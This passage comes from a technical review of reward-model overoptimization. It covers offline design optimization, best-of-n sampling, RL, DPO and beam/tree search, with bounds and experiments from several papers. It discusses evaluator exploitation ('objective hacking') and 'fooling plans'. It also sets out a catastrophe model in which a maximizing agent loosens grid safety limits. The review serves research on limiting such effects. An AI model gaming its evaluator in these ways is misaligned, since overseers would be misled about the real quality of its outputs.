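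Staying very close to past designs would avoid many of these errors but would also prevent much improvement. A method can sometimes beat every past design by combining parts from different ones. For example, if a robot's speed depends separately on its legs and its body, the best legs and the best body may both appear in past designs but never in the same robot. A model that has learned how each part contributes can still correctly predict the speed of a robot that has both.

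*Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization* (2021) adapts the evaluator to the search. During training, the method looks for designs that the evaluator scores highly and penalizes high scores on those that lie outside the data. The aim is to keep the evaluator from overestimating unfamiliar designs near the training set, so that a later search has fewer errors to exploit. In their review *Offline Model-Based Optimization* (2025), Kim, Gu and colleagues call such exploitation "objective hacking". They distinguish methods that try to improve the evaluator, like this one, from generative methods, which learn to produce promising designs directly. Generative methods bring back something like a base distribution.

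Some of the benchmark results have the same limitation as experiments with gold reward models. For the superconductors, Design-Bench obtains its "true" values from a second learned model, because making each proposed material would be too expensive. That model ranks held-out materials well (rank correlation 0.92), but it may also be wrong about unfamiliar ones.

### Where the evaluator has to be accurate

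High average accuracy does not guarantee that maximizing a learned score will find a good plan, even when the problem is easy to solve with correct scores. *Rethinking Learnability in Offline Data-driven Optimization* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviews a proof of this by Balkanski and colleagues for maximum coverage, the problem of choosing a fixed number of sets that together contain as many different items as possible. With correct counts, repeatedly adding the set that covers the most new items achieves at least 63% of the best possible coverage. A model can also learn from examples to predict the coverage of almost every choice accurately. Yet the fraction of the best coverage that any method can guarantee from a reasonable number of examples shrinks towards zero as the problem grows, because the examples do not reveal the details that determine the best choice.

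Qian and colleagues propose that, for some algorithms, it is enough for the model to be accurate on every option the algorithm evaluates while searching. An exhaustive argmax evaluates every plan, so it meets this condition only if its evaluator is accurate on all of them. If every plan has a positive true value and a score within 10% of that value, the plan argmax chooses is worth at least 82% of the best plan. This is because the chosen plan's score is at most 1.1 times its true value, the best plan's score is at least 0.9 times its true value, and the chosen plan scores at least as high as the best one, so the ratio of their true values is at least 0.9/1.1.

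A step-by-step search has a weaker guarantee than argmax but needs the model to be accurate on far fewer combinations. To choose ten sets out of 100, argmax compares about 17 trillion combinations, while the step-by-step method evaluates only 955. If the model's scores are off by up to 10%, the theorem in Qian and colleagues guarantees the step-by-step method about 30% of the best coverage, compared with 65% if the scores are exact, because errors accumulate over the ten steps. Nobody can list the 955 combinations in advance, because the model's errors influence which ones the search reaches.

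UGTL, a practical method, trains a generative model on plausible paths from worse designs to better ones. It had the best average rank, 3.1, among 25 methods on five Design-Bench tasks. An average rank does not show how large the improvements were or how far the predictions exceeded the true values.

### How much information a safe objective needs

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) examines how much information about the true objective a designer would have to give a perfect optimizer to make it safe. The agent has an exact model of its environment and selects the policy with the highest expected proxy reward out of all possible policies. A policy is a plan that specifies what to do in each situation. The proxy reward depends only on the outcome, and the designer fixes it before the agent learns about the environment.

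The paper defines catastrophe using two baselines. The first, V₀, is the best average true reward from a policy chosen without any knowledge of the environment or the true reward. The second, V̄, is the best average true reward from maximizing a proxy that carries no information about either. In the paper's example, a humanoid robot controlled by an untrained network falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless. A superintelligent robot that maximizes an arbitrary function of its camera images may rearrange the world to produce images that score highly. V̄ can therefore be much lower than V₀, and the paper calls performance catastrophic if it falls below a threshold V† between them.

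The simplest case shows where the main result comes from. In it, each outcome is either safe (worth 1) or unsafe (worth 0). Suppose the threshold is 0.9, and only 1% of outcomes are safe but 95% of policies lead to a safe outcome. Then V₀ is 0.95 and V̄ is 0.01.

The agent cannot bring about every outcome. Suppose it can attain each one with probability one in a million, independently of the others. This is equivalent to giving every outcome a random label from one to a million, then drawing one label and making only the outcomes with that label attainable. The agent brings about the attainable outcome that the proxy ranks highest.

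The designer has to fix the proxy before the draw, so its top-ranked outcome must be safe for about 90% of the labels. Without any information about the true reward, the top-ranked outcome for a given label would be safe only 1% of the time. The information needed to raise this to 90% is at least the KL divergence between a coin that lands heads 90% of the time and one that does so 1% of the time:

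0.9 log₂(0.9/0.01) + 0.1 log₂(0.1/0.99) ≈ 5.5 bits.

Outcomes with one label give no information about outcomes with another, so the bits required for all the labels add up to about 5.5 million. The designer cannot reduce this total by favoring some labels over others, because KL divergence is convex.

The general theorem has the same form. If the agent's average true reward is at least V†, then

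I(r\*; r̂) ≥ (1/p) × KL(V† ‖ V̄ + σ̄/2).

The left-hand side is the mutual information between the true reward r\* and the proxy r̂, and the designer's message must be at least that many bits long. For each outcome, an agent trying to bring it about has some average chance of success across environments, and the attainability p is the highest of these averages. The KL term is again the divergence between two coin-flip distributions, and σ̄ is the standard deviation of the true reward when the agent maximizes an uninformed proxy. The bound grows as particular outcomes become harder to attain, because the proxy must then rank more alternatives correctly.

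### How far the theorem applies

The 5.5 million bits in the numerical example fit in less than a megabyte, but they are a lot of human feedback, since a choice between two answers conveys at most one bit. The 100,000 labeled pairs in Gao and colleagues' experiments would provide at most 100,000 bits, although a reward model also learns about human preferences from the text used to train the underlying language model.

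Marklund and colleagues suggest far larger numbers for a coding agent that maintains an energy grid's software. They suppose that specifying one outcome takes terabytes and that a safe proxy may need to cover millions or billions of outcomes. But the theorem counts the bits needed to identify some safe outcome, which can be far fewer than the bits needed to describe one completely. If one outcome in a thousand is safe, identifying one takes about ten bits, however long its description. The requirement reaches terabytes only if safe outcomes are almost unimaginably rare.

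The theorem also assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent. Learning that one blackout is bad would then give no information about a blackout a minute later, whereas real reward models generalize between similar cases. A second version partly addresses this by grouping outcomes into cells. All outcomes in a cell have the same reward, so the designer has to convey it only once, but the rewards of different cells are still independent. The bound is the same except that p is now the chance of reaching any outcome in a cell.

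Marklund and colleagues argue that this may change little, because similar outcomes tend to be attainable together. At one extreme, an agent that can reach one outcome in a cell can reach them all, so the cell is no easier to reach than a single outcome. At the other extreme, if a cell contains a million outcomes, each with an independent one-in-a-million chance of being attainable, the agent can reach at least one of them 63% of the time, and the requirement in the numerical example falls from 5.5 million bits to about nine. The strength of the conclusion therefore depends on how closely the attainability of outcomes within a cell is linked, which the paper does not measure.

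The theorem also assumes that whether an outcome is attainable is unrelated to whether it is good, and that the designer never revises the proxy. In the grid example, an agent rewarded for fewer outages loosens the safety limits that trigger protective shutdowns, risking a much larger blackout. A designer who saw this could correct the reward. Marklund and colleagues accept that designers can usually fix a known failure, but argue that there are too many possible failures to exclude in advance, and suggest continual feedback as a remedy. They also note that current systems, which developers often train for a limited time and then freeze, do not explicitly maximize such an objective in use. There is a separate dispute about whether capable agents would behave like maximizers and whether anyone should build them to do so.

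### When weaker optimization is better

The same paper proves that limited optimization can beat no optimization, even if the proxy carries very little information. The agent starts with a uniform distribution over the best uninformed policies, whose average true value is V₀. It then exponentially tilts this distribution, weighting each policy by exp(λ × its expected proxy reward). At λ = 0 the distribution is unchanged, and as λ grows the agent approaches an argmax of expected proxy reward over the starting policies.

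For very small λ, the average true reward changes at a rate equal to the covariance between proxy reward and true reward across the starting policies. The proof uses a proxy equal to the true reward times a small positive number η, plus independent noise. Because the noise is independent, it adds nothing to the covariance, which equals η times the variance of the policies' true rewards. This is positive whenever some starting policies are better than others, so a small enough positive λ improves the average however large the noise is.

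Marklund and colleagues call this "Goldilocks' Law". It guarantees only that a suitable proxy and λ exist, not that every proxy helps, and it does not indicate how large λ can safely be. A proxy that is negatively correlated with the true reward among the starting policies would do harm from the start. In the running example, the covariance under the base distribution is about 0.90, so a slight preference for higher scores improves on random choice, but argmax over the million plans gets −10.

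## Best-of-n sampling

Best-of-n sampling draws n plans from the base distribution and chooses the one the evaluator scores highest, rather than searching over all plans. If n is 1, the planner returns an ordinary sample, and as n grows, its choice approaches the highest-scoring plan the base distribution can produce. Researchers often use the method as a baseline for more elaborate searches, such as beam search.

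The planner uses the scores only to rank the candidates, so doubling or cubing every score would not change its choice. An error matters only if it changes which candidate comes first. The planner will choose a bad plan that the evaluator has overrated if it outscores every other candidate, whether by a little or a lot. Even a small error can therefore change the choice when the top scores are close.

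### The output distribution

Because only rank matters, the planner's output distribution has a simple formula. Suppose that no two outputs have the same score. Let F(y) be the probability that a random draw scores no higher than output y, and F⁻(y) the probability that it scores strictly lower. All n candidates score no higher than y with probability F(y)ⁿ, and all score strictly lower with probability F⁻(y)ⁿ. The planner returns y if the best candidate is exactly y, which has probability

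q(y) = F(y)ⁿ − F⁻(y)ⁿ.

Factoring this formula gives a limit on the density ratio that is tighter than n for most outputs. The difference aⁿ − bⁿ equals (a − b) times a sum of n terms, aⁿ⁻¹ + aⁿ⁻²b + … + bⁿ⁻¹. Here a − b is F(y) − F⁻(y), which is the base probability p(y), and each of the n terms is at most F(y)ⁿ⁻¹. So

q(y) / p(y) ≤ n × F(y)ⁿ⁻¹ ≤ n.

Best-of-n sampling makes outputs at the very top of the evaluator's ranking nearly n times as likely as they are in a single sample. When n is 16, an output in the middle of the ranking becomes at least 2,000 times less likely.

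The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this ratio. If each output has a very low probability, an output that outscores a fraction u of the base distribution has a density ratio of about n × uⁿ⁻¹, whose logarithm is log n + (n − 1) log u. For the highest-scoring of n draws, log u averages −1/n, which gives a KL divergence of log n − (n − 1)/n.

Many papers treat log n − (n − 1)/n as the exact KL divergence between the best-of-n policy and the model it samples from. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that this formula is only an upper bound and can be far too high. Suppose a model has two equally likely outputs. Best-of-n returns the better one with probability 1 − 2⁻ⁿ, so the KL divergence never exceeds log 2 (about 0.69 nats), but the formula gives 5.9 nats at n = 1,000. The formula is accurate when the planner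 is unlikely to draw the same output twice. If no output has a probability above δ, the formula is too high by at most 2n(n − 1)δ, which is negligible for paragraphs of text but not for one-word answers.

The same paper bounds the win rate against the base distribution, as judged by the evaluator, at n/(n + 1). A fresh draw is equally likely to take any place in a ranking of n + 1 outputs, so it beats all n candidates one time in n + 1. The win rate is already 94% at n = 16, so a larger n can add little to it, although the proxy score can keep rising at much larger n.

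### Best-of-n in the running example

In the running example, where one plan in 1,000 is a fooling plan that scores 10 but is worth −10, best-of-n picks a fooling plan whenever it draws one, which happens with probability 1 − 0.999ⁿ. Otherwise it picks the best of n correctly scored plans.

| n | Chance of a fooling plan | Average proxy score | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.01 | −0.01 |
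| 16 | 1.6% | 1.90 | 1.58 |
| 30 | 3.0% | 2.28 | 1.69 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 3.22 | 1.32 |
| 250 | 22% | 4.41 | −0.02 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 7.51 | −5.13 |

True value peaks at about n = 34. By n = 250, the planner's choices have no more true value on average than a random draw, although their average proxy score is almost double what it was at the peak.

True value rises and then falls as n grows because the benefit of drawing more plans grows more slowly than the risk. Doubling n from 16 to 32 raises the average value of the best correctly scored plan by 0.30, but doubling it from 500 to 1,000 raises it by only 0.20. Each doubling also nearly doubles the chance of drawing a fooling plan, until that chance is large. At n = 16, the planner selects fooling plans 15.9 times as often as the base distribution produces them, close to the maximum of 16.

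The results would be the same if the evaluator gave the fooling plans a score of 1,000 instead of 10, but they depend heavily on the plans' true value. If that value were −1,000 instead of −10, best-of-16 would average about −14. The limit on the density ratio restricts how often the planner returns a fooling plan, but not how much damage one such plan can do.

### Measured curves

Researchers had often seen true quality fall under heavy selection, but Gao and colleagues were the first to measure the effect carefully. They sampled answers to a wide range of instructions from a language model with 1.2 billion parameters, selected by proxy reward model and recorded the gold score. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, they found that the average gain in gold score from best-of-n fits

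R(d) = d(α − βd).

The coefficient α describes how much selection helps at first, and β how quickly the benefit erodes. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β), where it equals α²/(4β), and returns to zero at twice that distance. The formula was chosen using values of n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results of an experiment with n up to 60,000.

After the peak, the gain declines slowly as candidates are added. If the peak comes at a KL divergence of 3 nats, which takes about 54 candidates, the formula implies that the gain disappears at four times that divergence, or 12 nats, which takes about 440,000 candidates. In the running example, the planner loses its whole gain between 34 and 250 candidates. The evaluators in the experiment evidently failed more gradually than one that is perfect except for a few disastrous errors.

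Gao and colleagues argue that ordinary noise lowers α by making the gold score rise more slowly than the proxy score. They attribute most of the fall in the gold score, and so most of β, to the reward model's errors on answers unlike those in its training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in training, a reward model may keep rewarding length beyond the point where it helps.

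Larger reward models did better. As the proxy grew from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, α and β changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of its size, and β fell. More training data also helped, although the trend was less regular. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were hardly better than chance. Training on the same 2,000 comparisons four times made no difference, but training on 8,000 different comparisons improved the results substantially. Weak evidence suggested that reward models with the same error on held-out comparisons withstand selection equally well, regardless of their size and amount of training data.

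Making the language model larger had less effect on exploitation. A 6-billion-parameter model gave better answers before selection than the 1.2-billion-parameter model and gained less from selection. But the two models' gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gaps between their proxy and gold scores were almost equal. This comparison covers only two sizes, both small by current standards, and Gao and colleagues warn that models able to manipulate a reward model deliberately might not follow the same pattern.

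The smooth curves are averages over many questions, and results for single questions are much more erratic. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", a small reward model choosing from ten candidates picked "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. With 100 candidates, it picked an answer about tornadoes, which had a much higher proxy score but a gold score of −0.34. With 30,000, it picked a description of a pothole, which had a gold score of 0.55, so the gold model rated a wrong answer above the right one.

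### Best-of-n against reinforcement learning

For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues fitted a different curve:

R(d) = d(α − β log d).

Because log d grows more slowly than d, the gold score falls more gradually after its peak. The formula cannot be right very close to d = 0, where it implies an infinitely steep rise.

In best-of-n, KL divergence from the original model grows only with log n. In reinforcement learning, each update starts from the model that the previous one produced, and without a penalty the KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. Best-of-n can make an output at most n times more likely, but reinforcement learning has no such limit, so enough training can make an output common even if the original model would almost never have written it. The fact that reinforcement learning appears to exploit the evaluator's errors less at equal KL therefore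 doesn't show that it is safer to run for longer.

Developers often add a penalty on KL divergence to keep a model close to the original during reinforcement learning. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, the penalty raised the proxy score at a given KL divergence but didn't measurably improve the gold score. It had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training earlier. They caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

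They also used the curve to estimate the benefit of collecting new human feedback and retraining the reward model during training. Suppose k rounds each cover an equal share of the distance d, and α and β stay the same. Each round then contributes (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)), so the total exceeds that of a single long round by βd log k. Retraining would offset some of the damage from unfamiliar answers but not the shortfall from ordinary noise. They did not test this extrapolation.

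Overoptimization can occur without a separate learned evaluator. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) studied methods such as direct preference optimization (DPO), which train a language model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. They trained models with up to 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts and used GPT-4 to judge the summaries. Win rates rose and then fell as the models moved further from their starting point. With loose limits on this distance, measured by KL divergence, performance peaked after only a quarter of a pass through the data.

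Gao and colleagues' curve for reinforcement learning fitted these results well, with half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence. But a quadratic in d, the form of the best-of-n curve, fitted about equally well. The data therefore support the general pattern of a rise followed by a fall, but they don't establish that each optimization method has its own formula.

### How much selection the training data can support

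Gao and colleagues found no simple law for the effect of training data, but Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose one in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*. They argue that if the evaluator learns from M comparisons and the planner's KL divergence is at most K, the achievable gain in true value grows as the square root of the smaller of log M and K.

The model resembles the one that Marklund and colleagues used for argmax. The true values of a large set of possible responses are drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Each response is admissible for a given prompt with probability p, so p measures how useful comparisons collected for some prompts are for others. The comparisons show which response in each of M pairs is better, and whoever chooses the pairs doesn't know which responses will be admissible for the next prompt. The base distribution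 doesn't depend on the responses' values.

Two separate arguments limit the gain. One uses only the KL budget. If R is the value of the chosen response minus the average value, then for any positive number t a standard inequality gives

t × (average of R under the planner) ≤ K + log(average of exp(tR) under the base distribution).

The base distribution ignores value, so R is normal under it and the last term is at most t²σ²/2. Dividing by t and setting t = √(2K)/σ, which minimizes the bound, shows that the gain is at most σ√(2K).

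The other argument uses only the data. The M comparisons involve at most 2M responses and give no information about the rest, whose expected gain is zero. On average, at most 2pM of the compared responses are admissible for a given prompt. Even a planner that knew their exact values could do no better than pick the best of them, and the highest of that many normal draws averages at most σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)). Combining the limits gives

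gain ≤ σ√(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

The first limit is close to what best-of-n achieves with a perfect evaluator. With 100 candidates, K is 3.6 nats, so the limit is 2.69σ, while the best of 100 normal draws averages 2.51σ. The data limit rises very slowly with the number of comparisons. If p is 0.01, 300,000 comparisons allow a gain of at most 4.2σ, and ten times as many raise this limit by only 12%.

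Aouad and colleagues also show how to come close to these limits. They take about √(2M) responses and compare every pair, which gives a complete ranking. When K and p√(2M) are both large, the planner can gain nearly σ√(2 × min{K, log(p√(2M))}). Since log √M is half of log M, this falls short of the upper limit by a factor of at most about √2. They advise letting K grow in step with log(pM). For best-of-n, where K is close to log n, this means increasing n roughly in proportion to the amount of training data.

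The theory predicts that the average true value of the selected responses will level off with more selection, but not fall. This is because the proxy score in the proof is a response's expected true value given all the comparisons, as in Smith and Winkler's remedy for the optimizer's curse, and selecting on such a score cannot reduce the average true value. A real reward model is a neural network that may not compute this expectation, so the theorem limits the benefit of more selection but doesn't predict how much harm it could do.

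To test the dependence on data, Aouad and colleagues used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They increased M from 600 to 300,000 by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons per prompt. They generated 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts and, for every proxy, recorded the highest average gold score at any n.

For the smallest proxies, the square root of log M explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80% for the square root of M and 57% for M itself. However, log M explained 99.0%, which was not significantly different. For the two larger sizes, the square root of log M fitted significantly better than log M when the gold model's labels had no added noise. The experiments therefore give much stronger evidence against fast growth with data than for the square root of log M over log M.

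The pattern held when noise reversed about a third of the labels. It also barely changed when exponential tilting replaced best-of-n, with a fit of 99.1% for the smallest proxies. In this setting, a planner's best attainable result depended on what the evaluator had learned and hardly on which of the two selection rules the planner used.

Aouad and colleagues' results agree with those of Gao and colleagues where they overlap. In both, the gain first grows with the square root of the KL divergence, and more data allows a higher peak. The results differ on small datasets. Gao and colleagues saw almost no benefit below 2,000 comparisons, while Aouad and colleagues' curve for their smallest proxies fits well from 600 comparisons upwards, which makes such a threshold unlikely. Newer base models may explain the difference. Aouad and colleagues fitted only the height of the peak, so the evidence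 for the shape of the decline still comes from the earlier experiments.

### A worst-case guarantee

In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) ask what best-of-n can guarantee when an engineer knows only the average size of the evaluator's errors, not how they are distributed. Let ε² be the evaluator's mean squared error on outputs from the base distribution. They compare the planner with some better policy, such as one that always gives correct answers. The coverage coefficient C is the ratio of that policy's density to the base distribution's density, averaged over the policy's outputs. If the base model is right 10% of the time and the better policy returns only the base model's correct answers, in the same relative proportions, C is 10.

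With true values between 0 and R, and n large enough compared with C, the planner falls short of the better policy by at most a constant times

R × C × log(R/ε) / n + √(n × ε²).

As n grows, the coverage term falls because the planner is more likely to draw an output as good as the better policy's, but the error term rises because the planner is also more likely to draw an output that the evaluator misjudges.

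The error term follows from the limit on the density ratio. The average error on the selected outputs equals the average, over the base distribution, of the density ratio times the error. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this is at most the square root of the product of the mean squared density ratio and the mean squared error, ε². The mean squared density ratio over the base distribution equals the mean density ratio over the planner's outputs, which cannot exceed n, so the error term is √(n × ε²).

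Huang and colleagues use an evaluator with one rare error to prove that no better analysis could remove this term. Suppose a bad output has a base probability of 1/(2n), and the evaluator overrates it by √(n × ε²), giving it the highest score. The bad output is rare, so it adds only ε²/2 to the mean squared error. But it appears among the n candidates at least 39% of the time, and the planner then always picks it. If ε² is 0.0001 and n is 1,000, the bad output has a probability of 1 in 2,000, and its score is about 0.32 too high on a scale from 0 to 1.

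This construction uses a different evaluator for each n, so no single evaluator has to follow the square-root curve. In the running example, ε² is 0.001 × 20², or 0.4. The average overstatement is 0.32 at n = 16, where the limit is 2.5, and 12.6 at n = 1,000, where the limit is 20. The limit is therefore very loose at n = 16 but fairly tight at n = 1,000, where the planner draws one fooling plan on average. An error does the most damage, relative to how much it lowers the evaluator's measured accuracy, when it is just common enough to appear among the candidates.

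Choosing n to balance the two terms gives a shortfall that grows with the cube root of C × ε². Huang and colleagues show that best-of-n has no better guarantee in general. No method that only samples and scores outputs can guarantee a shortfall below a quarter of the square root of C × ε², and their pessimistic algorithm matches that rate. Ignoring constants and coverage, an ε² of one in a million gives a shortfall of 0.01 at the cube-root rate and 0.001 at the square-root rate.

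Best-of-n does much better when the maximum of the better policy's density ratio is modest, as well as the average. The coverage term then falls exponentially with n, and with the right n the guarantee nearly matches the best possible one. Maths problems marked right or wrong are an example. If the better policy returns the base model's correct answers in their usual proportions, every correct answer has the same density ratio, so the maximum equals the average. The theoretical weakness of best-of-n may therefore show up less on such problems than on tasks with finer grades of quality, such as whole proofs.

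### Right answers against wrong ones

Huang and colleagues tested best-of-n on GSM8K, a set of about 1,000 school maths problems, with several language models and reward models. With OASST, a reward model with 1.4 billion parameters, accuracy rose and then fell as n grew, while the proxy score kept rising. The table shows the change in accuracy at n = 8,192, as a percentage of each language model's accuracy without selection.

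| Language model | OASST (1.4 billion parameters) | Gemma-RM (2 billion) | Llama-RM (3 billion) | ArmoRM (8 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini | −5.6% | +4.1% | +12.1% | +13.1% |
| Llama-3-3B | −4.4% | +11.5% | +27.4% | +30.5% |
| Mistral-7B | −12.1% | +22.5% | +58.3% | +63.7% |

The same amount of selection made results worse with the weakest evaluator and much better with the strongest. On one problem that Huang and colleagues examined in detail, ArmoRM gave its highest score to a correct answer. With enough candidates, best-of-n would therefore always solve that problem, even though ArmoRM misjudged many answers.

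*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) presents a theory of how accuracy changes with n. Best-of-n succeeds if the highest-scoring right answer beats the highest-scoring wrong one. For small n, this depends on typical scores. If the base model is right with probability p, and a random right answer outscores a random wrong one with probability a, then moving from one candidate to two changes accuracy by p(1 − p)(2a − 1). The second candidate therefore helps whenever a is above one half. An ordinary test on pairs of answers measures a.

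For large n, only the extreme scores matter. Suppose scores are normal, with mean μ_c and standard deviation σ_c for right answers, and μ_w and σ_w for wrong ones. The highest scores are roughly μ_c + σ_c√(2 log n) and μ_w + σ_w√(2 log n). If right answers score higher on average but wrong answers vary more, accuracy first rises and eventually falls towards zero. The two maxima meet at about

n\* = exp[(μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²)].

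This gives only the rough scale of the turning point, which depends strongly on the spread of the scores. Suppose right answers have a standard deviation of 1 and score 1 point higher on average. If wrong answers have a standard deviation of 1.5, n\* is about 7. At 1.3 it is about 260, and at 1.1 it is about 5 × 10²¹, far more samples than anyone could draw. Two evaluators with the same average scores and quite similar accuracy on pairs can therefore behave very differently when n is large.

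Kwa and colleagues' catastrophic result for heavy-tailed scores assumes that the errors are independent of true value. If the heavy tail comes from the right answers instead, an extreme score suggests a right answer, and best-of-n keeps improving as n grows. Even then, it improves more slowly than the number of candidates suggests. If a model is right 10% of the time, the chance that 100 attempts include no right answer is about 1 in 38,000, and this chance falls exponentially with n. With an imperfect evaluator and normally distributed scores, however, the chance of selecting a wrong answer falls only as a power of n.

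To find out which case is common, Yano and colleagues used six reward models to score 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 pairs of a language model and a mathematics or programming problem. Right answers had higher scores on average, but the scores of wrong answers often had higher variance, and this combination makes accuracy rise and then fall. Because the right answers aren't known in advance, Yano and colleagues estimate the two distributions from the scores alone to decide when to stop sampling. HedgeTune, from Khalaf and colleagues, instead uses examples with known true values to tune the amount of selection. *From Curiosity to Caution* leaves the reward model unchanged and makes the selection more pessimistic.

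## Tree search and beam search

Best-of-n uses the evaluator only to score complete solutions written by a language model. Beam search and tree search score partial solutions along the way and use their remaining compute on the ones that score well. If the scores are accurate, little compute is wasted on solutions that have already gone wrong. If they aren't, the planner may discard every good solution before it is finished, or build up a bad solution that the evaluator scores highly and that the language model would almost never have written in a single attempt.

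### How the searches work

*Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (Snell, Lee and colleagues, 2024) describes a beam search for maths problems. With a budget of 16, a language model writes 16 versions of the first step, a PRM scores them, and the planner keeps the best four. The model then writes four continuations of each, and the cycle repeats until the solutions are complete. A planner that keeps only one partial solution at each step is running a greedy search. *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide* (Joo and Klabjan, 2026) points out that best-of-n is the other extreme, in which every partial solution gets one continuation and the planner discards nothing until the end.

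To score a step, lookahead search has the language model continue the solution for up to k more steps, choosing the most probable next word each time. The PRM's score at the end of this continuation becomes the score of the original step, and the planner uses it to decide whether to keep that step. If the PRM is accurate, looking further ahead should give a better estimate, but it takes about k + 1 times as much computation.

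Nguyen and Ramanujan (2022), in *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, describe UCT, the most widely used version of Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS). On its way down the tree, the planner repeatedly moves to the option with the highest value of

average score + c × √(log N / n),

where n is the number of times the search has visited that option and N is the number of times it has visited the option's parent. The second term favors neglected options, and the constant c sets how strongly. Each new node's score, which comes from the evaluator or from completing the solution and scoring the result, goes into the running average of every node on the path. When the budget runs out, it takes the first step with the highest average.

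### One fooling path among 1,000

The evaluator's errors can affect these searches in three places. The planner may prune a good partial solution because its score is too low. The score may also be wrong at a leaf, a point where the search stops and relies on the evaluator. The backup rule, which turns leaf scores into scores for earlier steps, may carry one leaf's error up the tree.

Suppose each plan has three steps with ten options per step, giving 1,000 possible plans. As in the running example, one of them is a fooling plan with a proxy score of 10 and a true value of −10. Greedy search scores the ten options for the first step and keeps the best, then does the same for the second and third steps, using 30 evaluations in all.

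If the evaluator also overrates the beginnings of the fooling plan, ranking each above its nine rivals, greedy search always returns that plan. Thirty complete plans drawn at random include it only 3% of the time. If the evaluator overrates only the finished plan, greedy search has a one in ten chance of taking each of the plan's first two steps, so it finds the plan 1% of the time. Ten random plans, which also contain 30 steps in total, include it 1% of the time too.

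Step-by-step search is therefore most dangerous when the evaluator overrates a bad plan from the start. This can happen if the plan rests on a plausible but mistaken idea and the evaluator gives high scores to the first step and every later step that uses it.

The density ratio shows how large the effect can be. Suppose a planner samples w × b first steps and keeps w of them, then repeatedly samples b continuations of each partial solution and keeps w of the results, until the solutions have T steps. Each round can make a particular continuation at most b times as likely as under the base distribution, so the planner can make a complete solution at most w × bᵀ times as likely. The table gives this limit for ten-step solutions, with the language model generating 160 steps in every row.

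| Search | Partial solutions kept | Continuations of each | Highest possible density ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-16 | 16 | 1 | 16 |
| Beam search | 4 | 4 | About 4 million |
| Greedy search | 1 | 16 | About 1 trillion |

A plan that fools the evaluator comes near these limits only if it scores well enough to survive every round. Beam search can then regularly choose a one-in-a-million plan while generating no more text than best-of-16.

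### Averaging and taking the maximum

Suppose a planner has scored all 1,000 plans in the example and must now choose a first step. Under max backup, each first step gets the highest score of any plan that begins with it. The fooling plan's first step therefore gets the full score of 10, and the planner always chooses it.

Under mean backup, each first step is scored by the average of the 100 plans below it, so the fooling plan raises its branch's average by only 0.1. The other averages vary by about that much through chance, because ordinary scores have a standard deviation of 1. The planner takes the fooling plan's first step about 34% of the time, compared with 10% for a random choice. The protection is weaker closer to the leaves. Each second step leads to only ten plans, so the fooling plan raises its average by 1.

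Averaging also makes good plans harder to find. The best correctly scored plan has a value of about 3.2, which raises its branch's average by only 0.03. The planner is therefore hardly more likely to find it than if it picked a branch at random.

MCTS averages scores over visits rather than distinct plans, and it returns more often to options that have scored well. If half the visits below some step end at the fooling plan, that step's average is about 5. A longer search can therefore visit the fooling plan often enough to undo the protection that averaging gives a short search.

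In their survey, Wei and colleagues recommend max backup for programming tasks with tests and averaging for maths problems with a PRM. A single program that passes reliable tests shows that its branch is good, but a single high score from a noisy PRM may be a mistake. Some systems compromise by combining a node's own value with that of its best child.

### Beam search against best-of-n

Snell and colleagues compared beam search, lookahead search and best-of-n using the same PRM on 500 competition maths problems. They used a version of PaLM 2, which is far weaker than current models, with budgets of up to 256 solutions. They first tried a PRM trained on human labels of GPT-4's solutions, but found that even best-of-n easily exploited it. They suspected this was because PaLM 2's solutions were too different from GPT-4's, so they trained a new PRM on PaLM 2's own attempts.

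With small budgets, beam search clearly beat best-of-n, but its advantage shrank as the budget grew, and it often fell behind. Some of its solutions ended in repetitive steps that added nothing, and others were only one or two steps long. Snell and colleagues think the search was exploiting the PRM.

Snell and colleagues also sorted the problems into five levels of difficulty, according to how often the language model solved them without help. On the two easiest levels, beam search got worse as its budget rose from 4 to 256, while best-of-n did not. On the next two levels, beam search consistently beat best-of-n, and on the hardest level no method made much progress. They suggest that the PRM's scores are mostly correct on easy problems, so more search mainly amplifies its remaining errors. On harder problems, the model seldom finds the answer by itself, so the PRM's guidance helps more.

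Given this pattern, a planner can choose its method by problem difficulty. Choosing this way nearly matched best-of-n with a quarter of the compute, using 16 solutions instead of 64. The comparison excludes the compute used to estimate difficulty, which took 2,048 attempts per problem.

Lookahead search generally did worst at equal compute. Snell and colleagues attribute this partly to exploitation, since lookahead is the most powerful of the three methods, and partly to the extra compute it uses per solution. With the same compute, a planner that looks three steps ahead can generate only a quarter as many solutions. The experiment doesn't separate these two explanations, so it is weak evidence that looking ahead makes exploitation worse.

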